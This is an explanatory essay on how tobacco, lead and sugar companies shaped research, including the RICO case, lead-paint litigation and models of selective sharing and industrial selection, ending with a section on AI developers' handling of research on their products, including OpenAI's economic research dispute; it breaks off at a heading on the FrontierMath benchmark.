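In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. Minnesota and three other states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and to dissolve the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They also promised not to collude to suppress research on smoking and health, and to maintain public websites until 2010 with the documents they had produced in lawsuits.

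People had to travel to Minneapolis to read the documents in the warehouse there. In 2002 the University of California, San Francisco, opened a free, searchable library of the files, which now holds more than 14 million documents. Researchers no longer had to sue anyone or rely on what lawyers had chosen to show a jury. Hong and Bero used the files to reconstruct the history of the Japanese spousal study, and Forster's group used them to show that the industry's internal summaries of the science had been fair. That finding helped the companies' reputation on at least one point, and researchers could not have reached it from a collection of only the worst memos.

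### The racketeering case

The federal government sued on 22 September 1999. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the government first tried to recover some of what it had spent on smokers' medical care, but Judge Gladys Kessler dismissed those claims a year later. The rest of the case relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law that Congress had aimed mainly at organised crime.

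RICO forbids anyone associated with an "enterprise" from running its affairs through a pattern of certain crimes. The enterprise can be an informal group, and a pattern requires at least two crimes. The government said the enterprise was the cigarette companies and the bodies they had created, and the crimes were mail and wire fraud. Under the mail and wire fraud laws, each letter or broadcast that furthers a dishonest scheme is a separate offence, and the government listed 148. One was a July 1961 press release in which the Tobacco Institute claimed that recent research had "produced findings that weaken rather than support" the case against smoking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2006) quotes the release in an appendix to its judgment.

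The government cited the companies' 1953 meetings as evidence that they had acted together. At those meetings, the companies agreed not to advertise any brand as less likely to cause what the planning memorandum called "you-know-what".

Several features of the law matter for judging sponsored science in general:

- The case was civil, so the government had to show only that its claims were more likely true than not. A criminal court would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt.
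- A statement that is partly true can still be fraud if the speaker intends it to mislead. This covers selective sharing, at least when a company does it to deceive its customers.
- A company's intent depends on what particular employees knew when they made, ordered or approved a statement. The court can infer this knowledge from circumstances, including a pattern of company research that pointed to one conclusion.
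- The government did not have to show that anyone had believed the false statements or acted on them. A statement needed only to concern something that a reasonable person would consider important.

The last rule made the case easier to prove, but it also means we cannot learn from the judgment how many people smoked because of the industry's claims.

Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 witnesses in court, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits. Some of the evidence took more than a year to obtain. In October 2002 she asked an Australian court to help question Nicholas Cannar, a former head of British American Tobacco's legal department. He and the company fought the request, and the government's lawyers did not question him until June 2004, in a closed courtroom in Sydney.

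### Kessler's findings

On 17 August 2006 Kessler ruled against the companies in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking and second-hand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive and that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people smoking. They had also misled people about low-tar cigarettes and about their marketing to the young. But Kessler wrote in one heading that the companies had defrauded consumers "in most, but not all, of the areas alleged", and the government failed to prove that they had deliberately held back safer cigarettes.

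In Finding 4034, reproduced in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009), she found that over about fifty years the defendants "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents, including scientific reports. She also found that they improperly claimed privilege over many thousands of documents. They did this, according to the finding, to protect their public positions, defend themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation.

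The finding is that "different Defendants, at different times" did these things, so it doesn't establish that every company did all of them. But it makes separate, coincidental business decisions a much less plausible explanation for what happened to Victor DeNoble's nicotine research and the Reynolds "Mouse House".

Kessler also wrote, in a passage quoted by Discover, that the lawyers had carried out policies of document destruction and hidden behind "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege". But the government had not sued the law firms, and Blackstone Today says nobody filed ethics complaints against them.

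The companies appealed, and in May 2009 the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment. An appeals court accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, even if it would have decided differently. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore confirms that Kessler's findings were reasonable and that she mostly applied the law correctly, but the findings are still those of one judge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

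### The deleted emails

The companies also lost evidence during the lawsuit. In October 1999 Kessler ordered them to preserve anything that might be relevant. According to her July 2004 ruling in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, kept deleting emails more than 60 days old from the whole system every month for at least two years. Employees were supposed to print and keep relevant emails first, but at least eleven did not, including senior executives and a senior scientist. Philip Morris learned of the problem in February 2002, deleted more emails that month and the next, and did not tell the court until June.

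The government asked Kessler to presume that Philip Morris had marketed to young people, manipulated nicotine and failed to sell safer cigarettes. She refused because that would have decided much of the case based on emails nobody could read. She barred the eleven from testifying and fined the companies $250,000 for each, or $2.75 million in total.

The fine was small compared with the roughly $280 billion the government was then seeking. If losing the emails reduced the chance of having to pay that sum by one in 100,000, the loss would have been worth $2.8 million to the companies, slightly more than the fine. Kessler accused them of "reckless disregard and gross indifference" but did not find that they had deleted the emails deliberately. Still, a court that cannot know what has disappeared has no good way to set a penalty large enough to deter a company from destroying evidence on purpose.

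### Past profits and corrective statements

The $280 billion was the government's estimate of what the companies had earned through fraud. Making a wrongdoer give up such gains is called disgorgement, and the D.C. Circuit ruled it out in February 2005, during the trial. RICO allows the government to obtain orders that "prevent and restrain" future violations, but disgorgement is based on past gains, regardless of whether the defendant is likely to offend again. Losing the money might discourage future fraud, but the court thought this argument would justify any penalty that hurt.

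Kessler could therefore order only changes in future behaviour. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and barred the companies from reviving their old research bodies. The companies argued that the 1998 settlement already restrained them enough, but she disagreed because they had not fully complied with it and parts of it were about to expire.

Kessler ordered the companies to keep the papers they had disclosed in American lawsuits over smoking and health open to the public for 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. But she refused to make them publish all the information about health risks in their own files, so papers they had not disclosed in a lawsuit could stay secret.

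Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, addiction, low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine and second-hand smoke. She ruled on the wording in November 2012, and the companies appealed again. They objected most strongly to an introduction saying they had deliberately deceived the public. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit removed the introduction because it was about past conduct and gave readers no information about cigarettes. The court had ruled out disgorgement because that was also about past conduct.

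The tobacco companies' statements finally ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. In them, the companies said that a federal court had ordered the statements and that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans a day. They did not say that they had known smoking was deadly while denying it, although that was the main fact the lawsuit had added to the published science.

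### Lead paint in Rhode Island and California

In the lead-paint cases, much could depend on where somebody sued. A poisoned child's parents could rarely prove which company had made the pigment in decades-old paint, and the deadline for suing had often passed. Several governments therefore sued for public nuisance, a claim about harm to rights that the whole community shares. *Too Clever By Half* (Turley, 2021), a law professor's critical column, explains that a plaintiff who alleges a nuisance that is still causing harm can avoid the usual time limit and doesn't have to prove that the product was defective.

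Rhode Island sued the paint companies in 1999. The first trial ended without a verdict, but in February 2006 a second jury found Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium Holdings liable. The state estimated that cleaning up its houses would cost $2.4 billion. In July 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The court accepted that lead paint was poisoning children, but held that nuisance law was the wrong way to deal with it because the state had not shown interference with a public right, such as the right to clean water, and the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children.

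In California, ten cities and counties made a similar claim and won. In January 2014 a judge ordered Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, which had inherited an older paint maker's liabilities, to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing lead hazards from homes. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing of the danger, so old advertisements and trade-association papers were essential. In November 2017 an appeals court upheld the judgment only for houses built before 1951, because it found too little evidence of such promotion after that. The trial court then reduced the fund to $409 million, and the three companies settled for $305 million in July 2019.

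Two companies lost in California and won in Rhode Island over the same product. The outcomes differed because the two states' nuisance laws differ, so the split is not evidence of whether the companies had known of the danger.

New York City's lawsuit against the lead industry also let the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner see many of the industry's papers. They published a history based on those papers in 2000 and later testified for the governments suing the paint companies. Readers should know about that interest, as they should with an industry's witnesses, but they can also check the documents the two historians quote.

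### What courts do badly

A court can force a company to open its files, which no scientist or journalist can do. But it acts only when somebody sues, and the plaintiff usually needs an injury the law recognises and enough money to continue for years. Leaded gasoline harmed nearly everyone a little, so hardly anyone could trace a specific injury to one company. The sugar industry's files survived in a chemist's papers, and if he had thrown them away, no lawsuit would have recovered them.

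Plaintiffs also ask for documents that help them win, so an archive built from their requests will contain more about an industry's misconduct than about its ordinary work. Many suits settle, as Minnesota's did, so no judge or jury decides what the documents mean. When a court does decide, it rules on whether someone is legally responsible, and that ruling can differ from what the science shows. In 1998, a court threw out the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke over the agency's procedures, even though the smoke is harmful.

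The table shows how long this took. For the three tobacco harms, the evidence dates from the Surgeon General's reports of 1964, 1986 and 1988. For lead paint, it dates from 1943, when Randolph Byers and a colleague reported that 19 of 20 children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning later did badly at school. For sugar, it dates from the industry's own admission in 1950. Other starting dates are defensible. For example, counting from Doll and Hill's 1950 study would add 14 years to both intervals for lung cancer.

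| Harm | Strong evidence | Internal documents public | Court judgment | Years from evidence to documents | Years from evidence to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 1964 | 1994 (leak) | 2006 | 30 | 42 |
| Second-hand smoke and lung cancer | 1986 | 1998 (Minnesota) | 2006 | 12 | 20 |
| Nicotine addiction | 1988 | 1994 (leak) | 2006 | 6 | 18 |
| Lead paint and children | 1943 | 2000 (historians' article) | 2014 (California) | 57 | 71 |
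| Sugar and tooth decay | 1950 | 2015 (university archive) | None | 65 | None |

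## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Tobacco, lead and sugar companies all chose research questions that suited them, picked sympathetic scientists and withheld some unwelcome results. Fabricated data mattered little in any of these disputes. The cases differ less in these methods than in how many independent scientists the companies faced, which seems to have determined whom they could mislead. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that sponsored science, rather than lobbying or ordinary delay, changed what governments did.

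| Dispute | Who set the sponsored questions | What the sponsor withheld | Independent rivals | How it came out | How sure we are that it changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and cancer | A board the companies chose, and their lawyers | Company findings on carcinogens in smoke | Many | Leak and lawsuits | Moderately; tobacco-state politics also explain the delay |
| Second-hand smoke | Executives and law firms | Studies of smoke from the burning end of cigarettes | Many | Lawsuits | Moderately; industry comments probably delayed one federal report |
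| Leaded gasoline | Kehoe and the companies that paid him | A consultant's private view that there was some hazard | Almost none until the 1960s | Patterson's measurements and government archives | Fairly sure; officials had little other evidence |
| Sugar and teeth | The sugar foundation, with officials on its panel | Little that we know of | Some, mostly dependent on one government institute | University archive | Moderately; officials copied its text but may already have agreed with it |
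| Sugar and heart disease | The sugar foundation | Rat experiments, and its payment for the Harvard review | Many | University archives | Not very; the advice to eat less fat came first |

### Rivals with separate money

Many of the tobacco companies' critics received no industry money, and by 1964 scientists agreed that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry's funding does not seem to have led the field to the wrong answer, but it may have delayed action by smokers and legislators.

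Even specialists were wrong about leaded gasoline, because most of their evidence came from Kehoe's laboratory and hardly anyone with other funding could check his comparison groups. Kehoe said the science was settled, so someone who watched only for calls for "more research" would have overlooked him.

The sugar industry's effect on heart research is disputed partly because other sponsors also had a stake in the answer. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, point out that the British Egg Marketing Board and America's National Dairy Council paid for research on sugar and heart disease while the sugar industry paid for research on fat. The influence of sponsors with opposite interests may partly cancel out, but we can't rely on this because one sponsor may have much more money than the other.

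A computer model can run the same imaginary dispute with and without a sponsor, a comparison historians cannot make for the 1950s and the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Philosophers of science have modelled two of the methods that sponsors used in these cases. In the first, the sponsor misleads the public even though scientists reach the right answer. In the second, it shifts the scientists' own views.

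### Selective sharing

Selective sharing means passing on real results, but only those that suit one side. In 1954, for example, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to cigarettes.

Suppose each test of a harmful product has a 60% chance of a bad outcome, compared with 40% for a harmless one, and scientists can run 100 tests on a product that is harmful. If they put all 100 into one study, there is less than a 2% chance that it will show fewer than 50 bad outcomes, so the sponsor will almost certainly have no favorable result to quote. If they run ten studies of ten tests each, any one study has a 17% chance of showing four or fewer bad outcomes, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the ten will.

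Now suppose someone sees only a study with four bad outcomes out of ten. A bad outcome is 1.5 times as likely if the product is harmful (0.6/0.4), and a good outcome is 1.5 times as likely if it is harmless. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, *b* bad outcomes and *g* good ones multiply the odds that the product is harmful by

1.5^(*b* − *g*).

Four bad outcomes and six good ones multiply the odds of harm by 1.5⁻², or 0.44. Sixty bad outcomes in 100 tests multiply them by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. If two people start at even odds, the one who sees only the small study will put the chance of harm at 31%, and the one who sees all 100 tests will put it above 99.9%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they saw. Splitting the 100 tests into ten studies loses no information for a reader who sees all ten.

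*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model in which this happens repeatedly. Scientists choose between option A, which they know works half the time, and option B, which works slightly more often, although they do not know whether it is better or worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B, tests whichever option they favour, shares the results with colleagues and updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out doubting B and run no tests, but hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policy makers only those in which B did badly. For tobacco, choosing B would correspond to accepting that smoking is harmful.

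The researchers ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of settings and examined the runs in which the scientists reached the correct conclusion. In many settings, every scientist became more than 99% sure that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain it was worse.

The outcome depends on how much evidence policy makers get directly from scientists. If 20 scientists all test B in studies of ten, with the same 60% and 40% figures as before, then in a typical round each scientist a policy maker hears from multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.25. The propagandist, who has about three misleading studies to pass on, divides the odds by about 45. A policy maker who hears from four scientists multiplies the odds by about 26, which is too little to offset the propagandist, and so moves away from the truth. One who hears from five multiplies them by about 58 and slowly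 learns the truth.

Adding scientists does not necessarily help. If there are 100 of them and the policy maker still hears from only five, the propagandist has five times as many misleading studies to choose from and wins easily. A larger difference between A and B helps, and so do larger studies, because fewer of them give misleading results by chance. A long scientific debate makes things worse when the propagandist is winning, although earlier models suggested that slow agreement helps scientists avoid settling on a wrong answer.

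Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a sponsor that runs its own honest tests and publishes only the results it likes, as the varnish company did with its nine studies. Such a sponsor does best by running the smallest studies that others will accept. If it ran 1,000 tests of the harmful product as 1,000 separate studies, about 400 would show a good outcome, and it could publish those. Adding independent scientists always helps against this method. But sharing other people's results is cheaper, harder to detect and often more effective.

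Journalists can do something similar without meaning to. In another version of the model, a reporter picked one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when they saw all the results or a random pair. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used this rule to demand airtime for its side.

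The policy makers in the model are rather gullible. They never consider why a particular study reached them, and they count it twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar. The model also leaves out addiction, advertising and political donations. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the model cannot establish what happened with tobacco, but they think that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to believe these methods did much to delay regulation.

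The model seems to fit second-hand smoke better than smoking. Smokers' risk of lung cancer was so high that few studies would miss it by chance, so the companies had to rely more on suggesting other causes and objecting to the methods. Living with a smoker raises the risk by only about a quarter. Small studies of an effect that size often find the opposite, so a sponsor has plenty of them to share. Barnes and Bero found that even among reviewers without known industry ties, about one in eight concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful.

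### Industrial selection

A sponsor can also change what scientists themselves believe without persuading or corrupting any of them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and illustrates it with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent sudden deaths. He warned that the drugs could make the problem worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the irregular beats stopped. Their method took days or weeks instead of years, cost far less and made the drugs look good.

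Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. During the 1980s the quick measure gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. The drugs may have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

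Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could honestly have said that the money hadn't changed his mind.

In Holman and Bruner's model, 20 scientists compare a drug that succeeds 45% of the time with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so the success rates they measure vary slightly around the true ones. Each scientist starts by running 50 to 100 trials a round, and they all update their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to be copied. The sponsor pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method overrates the drug by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

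Suppose all 20 scientists run 75 trials a round, and the sponsor pays one of them to run 100 more. Her share of the field's trials rises from 5% to about 11% (175 of 1,600). Her colleagues then see more of her results, and the next newcomer is more than twice as likely to learn her method. As this repeats, the method spreads, even though no scientist's beliefs depend on who pays them.

In this model, the sponsor made the field less likely to settle on the better option, and more money made this worse. The money had no such effect when every scientist used the same method, because the sponsor had no reason to fund one over another. A variety of methods gave the sponsor more to choose from, although philosophers often recommend variety as a protection against bias.

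Public money did not automatically help either. Holman and Bruner added to their model an agency that funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials. A scientist who runs 60 trials with her own resources and 20 with the sponsor's would qualify, but a colleague who runs 70 without the sponsor would not. The agency therefore made the bias worse by rewarding sponsored work. When it ignored sponsored trials, its funding made the field more reliable.

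The model assumes that the sponsor knows in advance how each scientist's method will turn out, which is an obvious weakness. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version in which the sponsor has to learn this from results, and found that it could still move the field towards the wrong conclusion. They also doubt that a real agency could identify sponsored work well enough to ignore it, since scientists often fail to disclose their funding. In their model, awarding some funding at random worked well against the sponsor.

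The scientists in Holman and Bruner's model also copy each other's methods without debating whether those methods are good. Real cardiologists did debate this, and several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that showed the drugs were harmful. The model may therefore exaggerate how long such an error would last.

The sugar foundation's choice of Hegsted, who already blamed fat for heart disease, looks like industrial selection. The tobacco companies' choice of Clarence Cook Little does too, but his views didn't take over the field because too many cancer researchers had other funders.

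### Funding effects in other fields

If sponsors select scientists and results in these ways, sponsored research should favour them even when each study is competent. In Cochrane's review of drug and device research, sponsored studies favoured the sponsor about 1.3 times as often as other studies. Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often, so part of the effect seems to come from how researchers interpret their data.

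Studies that pool many trials to compare several treatments show a similar pattern. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* reports that company-funded analyses reached positive conclusions 92% of the time, although the benefits they estimated were not significantly larger than those in other analyses. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92% of the 303 trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of the 106 with mixed funding. These last two percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, because doctors may be more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

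The differences are larger in research on drinks. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached different conclusions for adults and children, making 18 conclusions in all. Two researchers classified them without knowing who had funded the reviews. Authors with food-industry ties found no clear link in five of their six conclusions, compared with two of 12 for other authors. That makes authors with ties five times as likely to find no link, though with so few reviews the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 19.

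All five of those reviews had ties to sugar or soft-drink companies or their trade bodies. The sixth, which did find a link, declared a tie to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. This is only one review, but it suggests that what the sponsor sells matters more than whether there is a sponsor.

Research on artificially sweetened drinks shows a similar gap. According to the corrected figures in Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), *Correction*, 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food-industry ties reached favourable conclusions, compared with 1 of 9 by other authors.

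A gap between the findings of industry-funded and independent researchers doesn't show which group is biased. Independent researchers also have careers and convictions, and Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether bias among them could explain the result. They thought this less likely, because the largest and best trials in children found that sugary drinks cause weight gain.

Industry scientists often defend their work as technically good, and they are frequently right. Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry, says there is no consistent link between sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods. Meat research may be an exception. Teimouri and colleagues gave studies with industry ties an average quality score of 61%, compared with 80% for the rest. But the industry group included more experiments, which scored poorly whoever paid for them.

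A sponsor can still mislead with sound studies by choosing safe questions or leaving some results unpublished, as the varnish example showed. O'Connor and Freeborn use sneezing to explain why good research on another cause can distract even careful readers. If you are sneezing and learn that the pollen count is high, a cold becomes less likely. Similarly, someone who reads sound research linking inactivity to obesity may reasonably conclude that soft drinks matter less, even if none of the studies tested them.

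### Six tests for captured research

The cases and models suggest six questions that help distinguish captured industrial science from open academic science. Most research falls between the two. For example, the Council for Tobacco Research let its ordinary grantees publish but mostly paid them to study subjects other than cigarettes. Needleman worked independently of the lead industry but refused to show it his data.

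1. **Who chooses the questions?** *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review research, describes the influence of food, soft-drink, tobacco, gambling and drug companies on research questions as well documented. It helps to ask whether any possible result could have cost the sponsor money. The dairy industry's grant to Hegsted passes this test, since his experiment could have gone against butter and did. Most of the tobacco council's grants fail it.

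2. **Who controls publication?** Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call burying internal research perhaps the simplest and least detectable way for a company to hold back evidence. Philip Morris blocked DeNoble's nicotine paper, and Ethyl had the right to approve the Bureau of Mines' reports. Such a right matters even if the sponsor never uses it, because researchers who know about it may avoid writing anything the sponsor would reject.

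3. **Can outsiders repeat the work?** They need the data and methods, and sometimes access to the product or the people in the study. Of the 409 industry-sponsored trials among the most cited, 359 had a full protocol available, but only five were recorded as making their data available to others. Outsiders also need to be able to try a different method, as Patterson did with lead.

4. **Do rivals have separate money?** Counting laboratories is not enough, since most American dental research depended on one government institute. Holman and Bruner's model adds that a public funder may end up following the sponsor if it rewards scientists for being productive. It is therefore worth asking how rivals get their money as well as where it comes from.

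5. **Can researchers dissent and leave?** DeNoble could leave Philip Morris but could not talk about his experiments there, whereas Patterson could continue his work on lead with other funders. Freedom to dissent does little good, however, if the sponsor has hired only people who agree with it.

6. **Do records survive, and can outsiders demand them?** Discovery can open a company's files, but a company that expects this may respond by learning less. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that British American Tobacco should "cease producing information" abroad that could help people suing the company, according to a memo quoted by Bero. The right to see a company's files is therefore much more useful if someone also has a duty to investigate whether its products are safe.

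## How AI developers have handled research on their own products

Technology companies pay for much of the research on whether their products do harm. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares this funding with the tobacco industry's, and takes its title from that industry's Project Whitecoat. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted anyone who had published a paper on the ethics of AI since 2015 as working on AI ethics.

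| Faculty | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Funded, as share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Working on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

Because so many cases are unknown, the true share for AI ethics could be between 39% and 71%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral fellowships and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie to the companies.

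These figures show a widespread conflict of interest, but they are weak evidence of influence. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than other AI researchers, so the companies may have been funding AI in general. Unlike Barnes and Bero in their study of reviews of second-hand smoke, Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded researchers concluded. They say they cannot prove that the companies intended to influence academics, because no lawsuit has opened the companies' files. They chose the tobacco analogy partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because colleagues had told them that peer review was enough protection.

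Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* found that six of the ten most frequent sponsors of leading computer science conferences belonged to five big technology companies. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that this did not show control. He said that companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' research agenda, and that the conferences he knew could survive without sponsors. But he agreed that academic research needed to counterbalance industry on questions of power and social effects.

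### How much of the field companies pay for

Estimates of industry's share of AI research depend on what researchers count. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences for acknowledgements of funding. Companies had funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year of data. An earlier study cited by Princeton CITP found corporate ties in nearly 80% of highly cited papers from 2018 and 2019, counting authors' employers as well as funding.

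Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022 that Gnewuch and Ruas examined. AI researchers therefore have far more independent money than lead researchers had in Kehoe's time. But an independent grant does not give a scientist access to a company's unreleased models or usage records.

Research on social media, where scientists have depended on companies for data for longer, may show where AI research is heading. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Readers could have learned of such ties from only 20% of the papers. The definition of a tie is broad and includes having written a paper with a company's employee.

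Industry ties were also unusually common in research on why people share false news, and unusually rare in research on how platforms spread information. Like the "safe" research that tobacco companies funded, this pattern directs attention to users rather than the product. However, the companies may not have planned it, and scientists may simply find headlines easier to study than a platform's private code.

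*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety research of five AI developers with that of six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. They gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the products, and there were large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, addictive features and copyright.

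The comparison with tobacco only partly fits. Alignment research can produce results that embarrass a developer, whereas most of the tobacco council's grants could not have hurt cigarette sales. But a developer also needs alignment research to make a product that works, and it has less commercial reason to find out whether the finished product is addictive.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

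In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses, and that at least two members of the company's economic research team had quit over this. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, *WIRED* relied on four sources for the departures and on anonymous sources for the claims about what OpenAI was holding back.

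One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham. He went in September 2025 and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) describes his farewell message to colleagues. According to *WIRED*'s sources, he wrote that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

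Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that *WIRED* saw. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems it finds, or that it should not publish research on a problem until it has a fix. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. That may be true, but the complaint was about what the team could publish.

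Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane became known for managing political crises for President Bill Clinton. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had a similar position in the tobacco industry, where it managed the companies' reputation and also ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in its early years. An executive in that position can influence research without forbidding anything, because researchers can guess what he would like.

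Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one of his reasons. He said he found it hard to write about everything he cared about because OpenAI was so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He did not accuse the company of hiding harm, and he still called it an exciting place for many kinds of work.

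More detailed accusations followed in the spring of 2026, when the journalist Jasmine Sun wrote about OpenAI in the *New York Times*. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on her article, says that several unnamed sources accused Lehane of stopping or sidelining research on five subjects:

- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
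- how ChatGPT influences people's career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane spoke to Sun on the record and did not deny that OpenAI had given some research a lower priority. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. An unnamed source described a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would not release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

If OpenAI does follow that rule, the public will wait longest to hear about the problems that are hardest to fix. In a 2025 article on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that asbestos and oil companies kept quiet about harms they could not fix without losing their profits.

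It is less clear that OpenAI suppressed results. Saunders describes the projects as work that OpenAI dropped, but also thinks the company produced long-run forecasts and kept them private. Withholding results because they were unwelcome would be suppression, but dropping a study before it had results would be part of choosing a research agenda, as every research organisation must. Sun's sources may know which happened, but no published document settles it. There are also good reasons to doubt long-run forecasts about such a new technology, as Saunders accepts.

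OpenAI has published some research on AI and jobs. *Modeling an AI jobs transition*, published in April 2026, covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs and identifies those most at risk of automation. But the company emphasised that early evidence "does not show a simple displacement pattern", a finding unlikely to hurt its business.

### The Economic Research Exchange

In June 2026 OpenAI started the Economic Research Exchange, a programme that could answer some of these criticisms. It lets outside economists use the company's tools and data to study how AI affects work and the economy. The first group, which OpenAI listed in August, has 14 teams from universities including Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley. With OpenAI's data, they may be able to study aspects of how people use ChatGPT at work that researchers without it could not.

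OpenAI controls who takes part and what they work with. It chooses projects partly for their "fit with Exchange priorities", and its own economists collaborate on them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the projects will have set milestones, "data governance, and review processes", and that it wants "credible, independent evidence". It does not say there who decides whether a paper is published, or whether other economists can use the same data to check the results.

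"Review" could cover very different powers. OpenAI has a duty to check that a paper does not reveal private conversations, and most researchers would accept a short delay for this. A right to approve conclusions would be much more serious. When General Motors paid the Bureau of Mines to test leaded gasoline, the company had a right to comment on manuscripts. Within two months, this had become a right for Ethyl to approve them. OpenAI could show which powers it has by publishing its contracts with the economists.

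Developers have also been hiring economists. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired three leading economics professors in about three months. All three had strong records as independent scholars and may go on saying what they believe, but each hire leaves one fewer senior economist with funding from outside the AI developers.

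### The FrontierMath benchmark

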